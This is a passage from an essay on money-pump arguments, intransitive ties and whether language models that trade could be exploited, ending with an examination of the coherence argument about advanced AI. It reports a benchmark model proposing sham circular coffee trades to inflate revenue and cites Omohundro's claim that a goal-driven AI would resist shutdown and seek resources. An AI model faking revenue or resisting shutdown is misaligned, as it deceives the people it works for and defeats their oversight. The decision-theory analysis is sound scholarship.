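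Gustafsson's argument for transitivity starts with the coffee drinker, who now cares only about taste and so has a tie triad but no strict cycle. Gustafsson's *souring approach* turns the ties into a strict cycle, which the Upfront Money Pump can exploit. The approach requires that any small loss breaks a tie. It also requires continuity, which ensures there is a soured version of A, called A⁻, that is worse than A but better than C.

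The collector's ties survive small losses, so that assumption fails. In a semiorder, the continuity premise fails as well. If A ≻ A⁻ and A⁻ ≻ C, then

u(A) > u(A⁻) + δ > u(C) + 2δ.

The continuity premise therefore fails for any two options whose utilities differ by more than δ but no more than 2δ. In a tie triad, B is within δ of both A and C, so A and C are at most 2δ apart. The premise thus fails for A and C, the pair the souring approach starts with. For the collector, a charge on print A would have to be more than $10 to be noticeable, but less than $5 for A to remain better than C.

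Gustafsson foresees a similar difficulty with agents that care only about discrete things, such as just-noticeable differences in pleasure. He suggests replacing the certain loss with a chance of a loss. A collector that applies its threshold to expected utility satisfies the continuity premise in this form. A 40% chance of an $11 charge reduces the value of print A by $4.40 on average, to $40.60, which is still more than $10 above C. The trader gets paid only some of the time but risks nothing. The assumption that a loss breaks a tie still fails, because print A with that risk is worth more than print B.

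Gustafsson has another pump, against mixed triads, that avoids the assumption. It requires only that improving one of two tied options does not make it worse than the other. But it supports a weaker conclusion, that strict preference is transitive, which is already true of every semiorder. He notes that the method fails on tie triads, because improving one of two tied options may make it better than the other.

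### Caution as a weakness

In his strongest reply, Gustafsson accepts that a tie can survive a small loss. He argues that such a tie has the same insensitivity he uses to identify a preferential gap, so a trader can exploit it in the same way, whatever we call it.

What the ties are called still affects what we can conclude from the agent's insensitivity to small losses. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the conditions under which a small change that fails to settle a choice reveals incomplete preferences. They suggest that this failure raises a problem for rational choice only if the preferences are complete. An agent with a tie triad has complete preferences if its ties are indifference, so on this view Gustafsson's relabelling might make the agent look more rational.

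His pump for gaps begins with a simpler pump that fails. An agent holds A and may swap it for B. If it does, it may then swap B for A⁻. It has a gap between B and each version of A, so neither swap goes against its preferences, but the two swaps leave it with A⁻ when it could have kept A.

Gustafsson argues that the agent should regret the first swap, because at the second it gave up B, which it did not prefer to A⁻. He also holds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later, so the first swap is a mistake even if the agent then keeps B. The general lesson is that, as a precaution, an agent should avoid any path that may lead to something worse than the alternative and cannot lead to anything better, which here means keeping A.

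The *Precaution Money Pump* exploits this rule. It requires two soured versions of A (A⁻ and the even worse A⁻⁻) and one of B (B⁻). There must be a gap between B and each of A, A⁻ and A⁻⁻, and between A and B⁻. The agent starts with A, and as before, accepting any offer ends the dealings.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | Offer 2 | Accept, because refusing may lead to A⁻⁻ and cannot lead to anything better than A⁻ |
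| 2 | A⁻⁻ | Offer 3 | Accept or refuse, because refusing leads to B |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 | Accept, because refusing may lead to B⁻ and cannot lead to anything better than B |
| 4 | B⁻ | Keeps A for free | Accept or refuse |

The agent pays at the first offer for something it could have kept for free. If Gustafsson's premises hold, this pump is forcing, unlike the simpler one.

### Two collectors face the same four offers

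The money pump depends on the symmetry premise that, if X can be made noticeably worse without giving the agent a preference between X and Y, then so can Y. Gustafsson's reason is that a preferential gap reflects some perplexity about how the two options compare, and this perplexity should remain when either one is made somewhat worse.

In a semiorder, two options tie when their utilities differ by at most δ on a single scale. Suppose X and Y tie and X has the higher utility. A soured X can be more than δ below X and still within δ of Y. But a soured Y that is more than δ below Y is further still below X, so the tie breaks. Only the better of two tied options can therefore be noticeably soured without breaking the tie, and neither can if their utilities are equal.

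For the collector whose view of money is blurred, print A is worth $7.50 more than print B. A charge on A is noticeable if it exceeds the $10 threshold, but A stays tied with B unless the charge exceeds $17.50. Any noticeable charge on B makes B clearly worse than A.

The preferences the pump requires also contain both of the four-option patterns that a semiorder forbids. A, A⁻ and A⁻⁻ form a strict chain, and B ties with all three, which is the three-and-one pattern. A and A⁻ together with B and B⁻ form the two-and-two pattern, which violates intervality. No choice of charges can therefore give the blurred collector the preferences the trader needs.

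The collector that values money exactly is more exposed to exploitation. It notices a $1 charge on either print, but neither charge breaks the tie between A and B. This collector satisfies the symmetry premise except when two prints differ by exactly $10, where any charge on the cheaper one breaks the tie. It also satisfies the original continuity premise, because print A with a $1 charge lies strictly between A and C.

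The next table shows both collectors going through the pump. The blurred collector faces charges of $11 for A⁻ and B⁻ and $22 for A⁻⁻, which are large enough for it to notice. The exact collector faces charges of $1 and $2.

| Offer | Blurred collector | Exact collector |
|---|---|---|
| 4: B⁻ or keep A | Keeps A, which is worth $18.50 more | May choose either |
| 3: B or go on | May choose either | Takes B, to avoid the risk of B⁻ |
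| 2: A⁻⁻ or go on | Refuses, because A and B are both clearly better | May choose either |
| 1: A⁻ or go on | Refuses, because A is better and B is no worse | Pays $1, to avoid the risk of A⁻⁻ |

The blurred collector ends with A or B and pays nothing. If the trader charged it $1 and $2 instead, all the options would tie and it would not have to accept any offer. It might pay the $1, but it would not prefer what it had before, so the principle of unexploitability would not apply.

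The collector's protection extends to any finite series of offers in which accepting one ends the dealings and refusing them all leaves it with A. This follows from the semiorder model and is not a published result. Working back from the last offer shows that the outcomes the collector might reach by refusing always include one at least as good as A and never differ by more than δ. An offer that ties with all of them preserves both conditions, and so does an offer good enough to replace them, because it must be better than all of them. Every outcome the collector might reach is therefore within δ of something at least as good as A, which makes it worth more than A minus a noticeable charge, so the collector will refuse to pay that charge.

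The exact collector could lose far more than $1, because the trader can raise the charge for A⁻⁻ to $17.50 before B becomes clearly better. The collector would then pay just under $17.50 at the first offer. Two prints are enough for this pump, because A, A⁻ and B already form a tie triad. If an agent can do arithmetic, always prefers more money, and accepts Gustafsson's rule of precaution and separability premise, its threshold on other comparisons leaves it open to his pump.

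### Remembering what was turned down

The exact collector can avoid the payment by remembering which offers it has refused. Thornley (2023) proposes a policy of this kind in *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on whether advanced AI must have complete preferences. An agent following the policy never chooses an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down.

In the Precaution Money Pump, the policy removes both risks that made the collector pay. By the second offer the collector has turned down A⁻, so it will not accept A⁻⁻. By the fourth it has turned down B, so it will not accept B⁻. The collector can therefore refuse the first offer and end with A or B without paying.

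The policy also stops the ordinary loop of free swaps. A collector that gives up A for B has turned down A, so it will refuse C. It can still end up with B, which is worth $7.50 less than A, and also pay $2.50 for the swap. But it never accepts anything worth over $10 less than something it has turned down, so its total loss is at most δ, however many offers it receives. An agent that accepts every tie can lose that much on each offer.

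Thornley argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B, because A ≻ B, but the agent prefers B to C. Then A ≻ C by transitivity, so both remaining options are worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have taken A, so the conflict never arises.

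The exact collector's strict preferences are transitive, so the argument applies to it. The argument does not help the dean's candidate, because keeping A for free in the Upfront Money Pump means refusing C at the third offer, although the candidate prefers C to A. An agent with ties can protect itself by choosing carefully when its preferences don't settle the choice, while an agent with a cycle has to act against a preference.

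### Does a refused offer still matter?

The premise of decision-tree separability rules this out. At the fourth offer, the collector can no longer get B. Only A and B⁻ remain, and it prefers neither to the other, so according to Gustafsson it would not be irrational to choose B⁻. The earlier chance to get B for free shows that refusing it was a mistake, but it gives the collector no reason to avoid B⁻ now, just as money already spent on a bad film is no reason to stay to the end.

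Memory rules are a form of *resolute choice*, a defence in which an agent sticks to a plan it would not otherwise have followed. Gustafsson considers six versions and rejects them all as answers to his arguments.

| Version | What the agent does after adopting a plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | Follows it even when it prefers not to | Choosing against one's overall preference is irrational |
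| Revision | Changes its preferences to fit the plan | This concedes that the original preferences were at fault |
| Constraint | Loses the ability to depart from it | Agents can still depart from plans, and binding oneself would be an extra option |
| Second-order | Acts on a higher-level preference for steadfastness | Its overall preferences should already include this |
| Fine-grained | Values an outcome more if it kept to the plan | Having once adopted a plan is no reason to care about it |
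| Conservative | Follows it unless it prefers not to | Departing is not irrational if the agent prefers neither option |

The objections to the first two versions are convincing against the dean's candidate. Thornley's policy is closest to the conservative version, where Gustafsson's objection is weaker. Gustafsson accepts that following the conservative approach does not itself violate separability, and that only the claim that an agent is rationally required to follow it violates separability. An agent may therefore take into account what it has refused without choosing irrationally at later offers.

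Gustafsson denies that this makes it rational to refuse the first offer. His argument for precaution does not depend on what the agent believes about its later choices, so it applies even to a collector that is certain it will never accept A⁻⁻ or B⁻. That collector would keep A or get B for free, yet according to the argument it should have paid. This is hard to accept as advice, since the payment insures against a choice that the collector knows it will not make.

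His position is easier to defend as a claim about preferences. The exact collector's preferences do not lead it to avoid B⁻ at the fourth offer, so it needs a separate rule for that. An agent whose preferences are complete and fully transitive needs no such rule, because backward induction alone keeps it from paying for what it could have had for free. The difference is real, but it does not show that the agent with the rule will lose money.

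In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general result for a similar rule. Among the plans that are still acceptable, the agent picks one that was not strictly worse than any plan available earlier. When the agent knows what it will be offered, it never ends up with something strictly worse than it could have had, whether it replans at each step or uses backward induction. Petersen also extends the result to cases with uncertainty.

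The proofs assume that the agent's weak preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. If ties count as indifference, a tie triad is such a cycle, because A ≻ C, C ~ B and B ~ A. Petersen's rule eliminates any option that is worse than another, and then any option that the agent ranks as indifferent to an eliminated one. In a tie triad, this removes C, then B, then A, so no options remain.

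If the ties count as gaps, the cycle disappears. The result then applies to both collectors, because their strict preferences are transitive. Gustafsson's reply treats ties that a noticeable loss does not break as if they were gaps. If we accept that comparison, the exact collector can also use a defence designed for gaps, and whether that defence is enough depends on separability.

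## Whether a language model that trades would lose money

A language model that favours whichever option it reads first would lose money to a trader who chooses the order of the options. This follows from the position-bias model that explains many measured ties. No one appears to have tested this prediction with actual trades, and the evidence on whether models act on their stated preferences is mixed.

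### When the trader decides the order

Suppose a model holds item x, and a trader asks it to choose between keeping x and taking item y at a price p. As in the earlier derivation, the model adds a bonus β to the option that comes first and picks the option with the higher total, but β is now in dollars.

- If the offer comes first, the model accepts when u(y) − p + β ≥ u(x). The most it will pay is u(y) − u(x) + β.
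- If keeping x comes first, the model accepts when u(y) − p > u(x) + β. It will pay only less than u(y) − u(x) − β.

If the two items are equally good, the model will therefore pay up to β for the swap when the offer comes first. When the offer comes second, the trader would have to pay the model more than β to get it to make the same swap.

The next table applies this to the collector's three prints, worth $45, $37.50 and $30, with a bonus of $10.

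| Trade | Offer first | Current print first |
|---|---|---|
| A for B | Model pays up to $2.50 | Trader must add more than $17.50 |
| B for C | Model pays up to $2.50 | Trader must add more than $17.50 |
| C for A | Model pays up to $25 | Model pays less than $5 |

If the offer always comes first, one loop can cost the model $30, or 3β, as much as it costs a collector who accepts every tied trade. The collector could refuse those trades, but the order of the options decides every tie for the model. Someone who controls the order can therefore money-pump the model reliably, whereas the collector's preferences only make a pump possible.

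The loss does not depend on intransitivity, because the model's utilities rank the prints A, B, C. The trader needs only two prints, and can charge $2.50 to swap A for B and $17.50 to swap B back for A, which costs the model $20. Charging $10 to swap a print for an identical one might not work, since a model may detect that it would gain nothing.

The method that Buchanan and Foster used for portfolios could express the bonus for the first position as an amount of expected return. It estimates a constant for the first position and how the logit gap depends on expected return and risk. Dividing the constant by the coefficient on expected return gives how much less expected return the first portfolio could have and still be chosen.

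If a coin toss decides the order, the model loses as much per offer as a collector who settles ties at random. This halves the loss if the trader charges full price for every swap. The loss falls by only about 40% if the first two swaps are free and the return to A costs $4.90, because the model accepts the return in either order.

The model avoids the loss if it is asked about each trade in both orders and trades only when it accepts both times. It then makes only trades that it strictly prefers in a semiorder with threshold β, and a trader cannot profit from a loop of such trades. But the model also misses gains of up to β on each offer. A developer who can read the logits can avoid this by using the corrected gap, so that each decision depends on the model's utilities.

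These results are derived rather than observed, and they assume that a bias found in comparisons applies equally to offers and that the model has no separate tendency to keep what it has or to say yes. They also depend on who writes the text the model reads. A trader who writes the message setting out the choice controls the order of the options, but a developer can remove that control with software that turns every offer into a standard question. Any loss would fall on the person or company the model trades for.

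### The experiments that come closest

In an early experiment, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, counted cycles in the preferences of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 over cards in Dominion, a game in which players build a deck by acquiring cards. They drew 50 random sets of six cards and asked, for every pair in a set, which card the model would rather have in a given state of the game. They then showed the model a cycle in its answers and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove it. To limit the effect of wording, they asked this in three ways, each with a version about keeping the cycle and a version about removing it.

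GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, chose to remove them every time with all six prompts. Ignorance of the game is unlikely to explain the cycles, because both models nearly always chose correctly when one card was strictly better.

Position bias might explain some of the cycles. The researchers compared every pair of cards in each set of six in both orders. If both answers were counted, a preference that changed with the order would form a cycle of two cards. A model that always picked the first card would then have 409 cycles in every set, the maximum possible. In any case, the models only answered questions and had no money or goods at stake.

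No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have offered a language model a series of trades to see whether it would pay to end up with what it started with. The closest is a 2025 conference paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, *Dutch books and money pumps*. Andrews (2026) writes in *Revealed Rationality* that the paper shows traders can exploit models by building money pumps from their intransitive orderings. A pump built from a model's recorded answers identifies which trades to offer, but the model might still refuse them.

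*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) makes a similar calculation for beliefs. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets on which one side loses money whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar asked models for the probabilities of events constructed from stock returns, then computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. Such details, like order, let the person who writes the question influence the answer.

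Models seem more consistent when they divide a budget than when they choose between two labelled options. Chen and colleagues (2023), whose results Andrews summarises, had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in four areas, including food and financial risk. Its average critical cost-efficiency index was above 0.997 in each, higher than people's in comparable experiments. An index of 0.997 corresponds to a just-noticeable difference of about 0.3%, by Dziewulski's result. The test used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so a harder test might reveal more inconsistent choices.

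Language models sometimes trade in circles on purpose. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), models run coffee businesses in a simulated economy. GPT-6 Astra, which had a revenue target to meet, proposed that it and another roaster each buy 30 kilograms of coffee from the other at $1,000 a kilogram, about 33 times what consumers would pay. When GPT-6 Astra also ran the other business, the two carried out such trades. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined, saying the revenue would have no economic substance. Models that can plan or recognise an obvious loop of trades may be harder to lead into one without their noticing.

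### Must a next-word predictor have cyclic preferences?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that traders will always be able to exploit language models because of how the models produce text. The argument has three premises:

- *Next-word prediction.* A model gives each possible answer a probability and outputs either the likeliest answer or a random draw.
- *Semantic coherence.* The probabilities follow the meaning of the sentences, so answers about different pairs all reflect one distribution over complete rankings.
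- *Uncertainty.* The model spreads its probability over several rankings, since training rewards it for matching varied text and discourages extreme predictions.

In Goldstein's example, a model gives the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C a probability of 40%, and gives B ≻ C ≻ A, C ≻ A ≻ B and C ≻ B ≻ A 20% each. The total probability is 60% for each of A ranking above B, B above C, and C above A. A model that always gives its most likely answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. A trader can charge a small price for each swap, as in the dean's scheme.

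The argument concerns strict cycles. In Goldstein's example, every ranking with a tie has probability zero, so the example doesn't show that a model with tie triads is exploitable.

For a cycle, the rankings have to disagree in a circular way, as in Condorcet's example. Goldstein therefore also claims too much in saying that, given semantic coherence, a cycle requires only that the model spread its probability over enough rankings. Bradley–Terry noise on a single scale spreads probability over every ranking without producing a cycle. For example, if A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 logits, the most likely ranking has a probability of only 49%, but the most likely answers are still A over B, B over C and A over C. Goldstein acknowledges later in the paper that much depends on whether the rankings largely agree.

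Goldstein says that two rankings are enough if the model draws its answers at random. But the rankings A ≻ B ≻ C and B ≻ A ≻ C disagree only about A and B, so no mixture of answers from them forms a cycle of three. The model could still pay to swap A for B and, on a later draw, pay to swap back, but it would then lose money because its ranking changed between draws, not because its preferences were intransitive.

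Goldstein expects the patterns behind this incoherence to be "utterly ordinary", but studies often find few cycles. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 generally satisfied transitivity, and that only the versions trained for chat or instructions violated it. *Do large language models rank moral values?* found that 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking, with little evidence that the models were sampling from several rankings. Each set used only one presentation order, so position bias could explain some of the 24 failures.

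Position bias also violates semantic coherence, because a question means the same thing whichever option comes first. Goldstein's argument therefore does not apply to models with this bias, although a trader who controls the order of the options can still exploit them.

### Do models act on their stated preferences?

A trader profits only if the model's answers carry over to its actions. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this for donations in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It had five leading models choose between every pair of 72 possible recipients, varying the order of the options, and compared the resulting rankings with the models' behaviour in separate conversations.

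| Behaviour | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Very close (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Close (0.80 to 0.91) |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win a donation | Two models were more accurate for preferred recipients, by less than one percentage point; one showed the opposite pattern and two no clear relation |
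| Complex tasks with many steps | No evidence of an effect |

Accepting an offer resembles the first behaviour, because in both cases the model names one of two options. Preferences may therefore carry over to trades even if they do not make a model work harder. But Slama and colleagues asked for advice about a user's money, which differs from managing a balance over many exchanges.

Other experiments on effort have had conflicting results. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, seven models did four kinds of writing task after being told that a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if their entry won. None wrote reliably better for outcomes it had said it preferred, although telling the models to try harder improved their work. But in *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted with a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the donation.

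*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict the outcomes of games, then compared the predictions with the models' choices in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own monetary payoff, so a bonus or threshold estimated from questions may be a poor guide to the prices a model would accept.

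### What memory and written reasoning would change

Goldstein's pump requires the trader to ask each question in a new conversation. If the model can see its earlier answers, it can make the next one consistent with them. A model that has chosen A over B and B over C can then choose A over C, even if it would have chosen C over A in a new conversation. Goldstein likens this to resolute choice. GPT-4 removed every cycle that Lucassen and colleagues showed it, which suggests that some models would make their answers consistent if they could see them.

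Models also react to a partner who exploits them openly. In the repeated games of *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), they retaliated against defection in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. Some were slow to retaliate, and Claude Opus 5 lost 19.6 units of utility as a supplier before it stopped cooperating. A money pump may be harder to detect than a broken contract, because the trader running the pump keeps every promise.

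Memory limits the loss but does not remove it. If the collector follows Thornley's policy, which rules out anything strictly worse than an option already refused, it can still lose up to its threshold in total. A trader could also get around a model's memory by starting a new conversation or dealing with another copy of the model. To prevent this, the developer would have to attach the record of trades to the account and show it to every copy.

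Written reasoning could reduce position bias, since a model that works out what each option is worth has less need to rely on the order. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that models using more reasoning tokens followed the axioms of expected utility, which include transitivity, substantially more closely. Buchanan and Foster required an immediate one-token answer, so their figures may overstate the bias of an agent that reasons before it trades. But several models that write out their reasoning still failed Chawla and colleagues' test for a single ranking.

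### An experiment that would settle the question

The first step in the experiment would be to find tie triads. A researcher could give a model a client's brief, such as choosing prints for an office, and have it compare every pair of 30 prints repeatedly in both orders. The researcher would use half of the answers to select the triads and the other half to confirm them, because some triads found in a single set of answers would be flukes.

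The researcher would next put prices on the swaps. Ford and colleagues ask how much the price of one item would have to change to make a buyer indifferent between two offers. If the researcher asks this about swapping A for B, B for C and C for A, the three answers should add up to zero. If the total is positive, a trader could take that amount from a model that traded at its own stated prices. The researcher would then find the highest price the model actually accepts for each swap, once with the offer first and once with the current print first. Half the difference between those two prices is β, and their average is the difference in value between the prints.

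In the trading stage, the model starts with print A and $100, and the client keeps whatever remains. A scripted trader offers B for A, C for B and A for C at $1 a swap, repeats any offer the model refuses, and stops after 30 offers. The table shows how much the model should pay on average under each view, if the prints are worth $45, $37.50 and $30 and the bonus or threshold is $10. The last row is instead for three prints in a strict cycle, with each preference worth more than $1. The last column is for a second test, in which the trader only swaps A and B back and forth.

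| View | Offer first | Current print first | Random order | Trade only if both orders agree | A and B only, offer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position bias | $30 | $0 | About $18 | $0 | $30 |
| Threshold, keeps its print in a tie | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Threshold, chooses at random in a tie | About $18 | About $18 | About $18 | About $10 | $15 |
| Threshold, accepts in a tie | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
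| Strict cycle, gives its likeliest answer | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 | $1 |

Only position bias predicts that the loss will disappear when the current print comes first. The two-print test distinguishes a strict cycle from a habit of accepting swaps between tied prints, because a model with a cycle will pay to swap A for B but not to swap back.

The researcher should also run each test with a third answer, "no preference", and tell the model that choosing it means keeping the current print. A model that recognises its ties could use this answer to avoid paying, but one that follows the order because it cannot tell that two prints are close would still lose money.

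Repeating the tests with and without a record of earlier trades, and with and without written reasoning, would show which of the two protects the model. If the record does, payments should stop after about one loop, or $3. If reasoning removes the position bias, the results should no longer depend on which option comes first. The researcher should also include some triads in which A is clearly better than B and B clearly better than C. A model that pays to trade down in those tends to accept offers regardless of their value, so its losses on the tie triads would be little evidence about indifference.

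## The coherence argument about advanced AI, premise by premise

The coherence argument predicts that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility, because traders could exploit any other system and something would then correct it. An agent with intransitive ties need not be exploitable, and if it is, it can often protect itself by changing how it handles ties without making them transitive. But an agent that ignores differences below a threshold still pursues its goals when enough is at stake, so the argument's failure in this case is only weak evidence against goal-directed AI.

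### From circular journeys to utility functions

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a March 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The agent drives in circles, using time and energy without improving its situation by its own standards.

Competitors have an incentive to find such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection push agents towards rationality. Omohundro points out that this pressure only removes weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. But a self-improving AI could examine its own design for every possible weakness and remove those it can fix without using too many resources. In the limit, it would maximise expected utility. He concludes that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to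 acquire resources, because both would help it win more games.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a mushroom slice, they pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swap for free to onion and back to mushroom. This is a *dominated strategy*, because keeping the first slice and the penny would have been strictly better. Yudkowsky presents the example as one of a large family of "coherence theorems" that point towards expected utility, although he says in a footnote that the essay's demonstrations are intuitive arguments rather than proofs.

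The pizza example counts only against strict cycles. In a tie triad, at least one of the free swaps is between tied toppings, so the person has no reason to make it. Another footnote sets aside preferences too weak to be worth a penny and replaces them with a stronger one. This leaves out the difficult case, because tie triads arise from differences too small to matter to the agent.

Researchers now use the same axioms to measure language models. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. They state that a utility function can then represent these preferences, giving one option higher utility than another exactly when the agent strictly prefers it. But their definition of transitivity mentions only strict preference, so a tie triad counts as coherent. No such utility function fits a tie triad, because the two ties would force all three options to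 have the same utility, even though the agent strictly prefers one of them to another. This does not undermine their measurements, which rely on a statistical model that allows for imperfect fit.

With its hidden steps written out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The system has preferences over outcomes.
2. These preferences violate an axiom of expected utility theory.
3. Because of the violation, someone could lead the system through a series of choices that costs it something for nothing.
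4. Someone will do this, or the system or its developers will foresee it.
5. Training or self-correction will remove the violation.
6. The system will therefore end up acting as if it maximises expected utility.

### What the theorems prove

The best-known theorem behind the argument, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, has four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity here means that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. An agent that applies a constant threshold to expected utility satisfies continuity, and it satisfies completeness if its ties are indifference. It violates transitivity and independence.

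The theorem therefore implies that this agent does not maximise expected utility, but it does not imply that the agent will lose anything. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley makes this objection to all the results of this kind that writers on AI cite.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility maximisation | Any link to losses or exploitation |
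| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability may accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any link to preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities | A reason to accept completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

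The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs, but it assumes transitivity, so it does not apply to an agent with a tie triad.

Part of the dispute is about what "coherence theorem" means. Yudkowsky uses the term for any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. Dutch book arguments and the complete class theorem fit that description. However, the prediction about AI requires a result showing that any agent that avoids losses satisfies all four axioms, and none of the results in the table shows this.

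Gustafsson's money pumps are meant to fill this gap, but they are arguments with disputable assumptions rather than theorems. Thornley adds that the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. This objection helps an agent whose ties are really preferential gaps, but not one that is indifferent.

Thornley's answer on completeness itself is the memory policy that also protected the collector, under which an agent never chooses anything strictly worse than an option it has turned down. Over a single series of offers, such an agent may look just like a maximiser, since some utility function fits almost any short record of choices. Over many series, however, it can reliably choose A over A with a $1 charge, yet choose either of them over B on some occasions and B on others. A maximiser could not do this, because if it were indifferent between B and both versions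 of A, it would also have to be indifferent between the two versions.

### Would the agent gain by ranking its ties?

A different reply is that an agent with gaps loses out even if nobody exploits it. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine two friends who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
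| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings. John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair can therefore get stuck with mushroom when two swaps would have led to pepperoni.

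Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which each friend gives up some vetoes. Suppose the pair will have ten chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 20 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John agrees to all ten, and David agrees to let each of the 20 go ahead with probability one half. On average, ten mushroom pizzas become anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas become pepperoni, so the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and each friend gains ten units of utility. The randomness matters because David would gain nothing overall if all 20 swaps went ahead.

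They conclude that a system with such preferences has an incentive to complete them, and that only a utility maximiser has no further incentive of this kind. Their argument applies directly to intransitive ties because the pair's preferences form a tie triad. These preferences also form a semiorder, although neither friend has a threshold. The only order that fits the semiorder puts anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni, which is also the order the contract creates.

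The collector from the earlier sections has a single utility scale, so it doesn't need a contract. Its prints A, B and C are worth $45, $37.50 and $30, and its threshold is $10. Suppose it holds B and will receive two free offers, each equally likely to be A or C. If it refuses ties, it keeps B. If it ranked the prints exactly, it would get A three quarters of the time, for an average gain of about $5.63.

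That gain is below the threshold, so a collector comparing the two policies for one occasion would be indifferent between them. Over two such occasions the gain is $11.25, and the collector would strictly prefer to rank the prints exactly. An agent that plans far enough ahead therefore has a reason to resolve its ties, as long as the gain outweighs the effort of working out the ranking. This reason remains even if the agent never meets a dishonest trader, because it would still miss opportunities by leaving the ties unresolved.

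Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the friends ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, which would be odd in a single agent. A designer or a training process could supply the foresight, however. They also acknowledge that the friends might expect different offers and fail to agree on terms.

Their definition also allows a maximiser to have a threshold, a small incentive it requires before it trades, like the difference between a dealer's buying and selling prices. They intend this for options with equal utility, and it would be harmless if the incentive were smaller than every nonzero difference in utility. If some unequal options differed by less than the incentive, the trades the maximiser was willing to make would again form a semiorder and could include tie triads.

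### Testing each premise on intransitive ties

Experiments partly support the premise that current language models have preferences over outcomes. A single ranking of outcomes predicts most of a model's choices in several areas, and these preferences carry over to advice and donations, though not clearly to effort on long tasks.

The source of the ties determines whether the preferences violate an axiom. A real indifference threshold violates transitivity of indifference by definition. If a constant position bias produces the ties, the model's underlying utilities may satisfy every axiom, and only the recorded verdicts violate one. A trader who controls the order of the options could still exploit the model, but making its utilities more coherent would not prevent this.

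The premise that a violation makes the agent exploitable is not true in general, because a trader cannot force a loop on an agent that applies one threshold to everything, including money. It is true of an agent that accepts every tie and of one that ignores small differences in each part of a package. If Gustafsson's assumptions are correct, his Precaution Money Pump also works against an agent that notices every dollar.

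Yudkowsky gives a separate money pump for violations of independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an added coin toss that may cancel the prize. Before the toss, such a person pays a penny to move a switch from the $1 million to the $5 million gamble. If the toss doesn't cancel the prize, they pay another penny to move the switch back to the now certain $1 million.

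A threshold violates independence more mildly, since it can weaken a preference to a tie but not reverse it. Suppose the collector will win a print if a coin lands tails, and a switch determines whether the print is A or C. Before the toss, the collector has no preference between the two settings, but after tails it would pay up to about $5 to have A. A trader can profit only if the collector first lets someone move the switch from A to C, and the collector has no reason to allow that.

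Ties can also explain trades that look incoherent. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another for three. She ends with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with. No fixed exchange rate makes all three trades worthwhile. But if she values an orange at three and a third apples, none of the trades costs her more than one and a third apples, so a threshold of that size would make them all ties. She loses the three apples by accepting tied trades, which she could have refused without losing anything.

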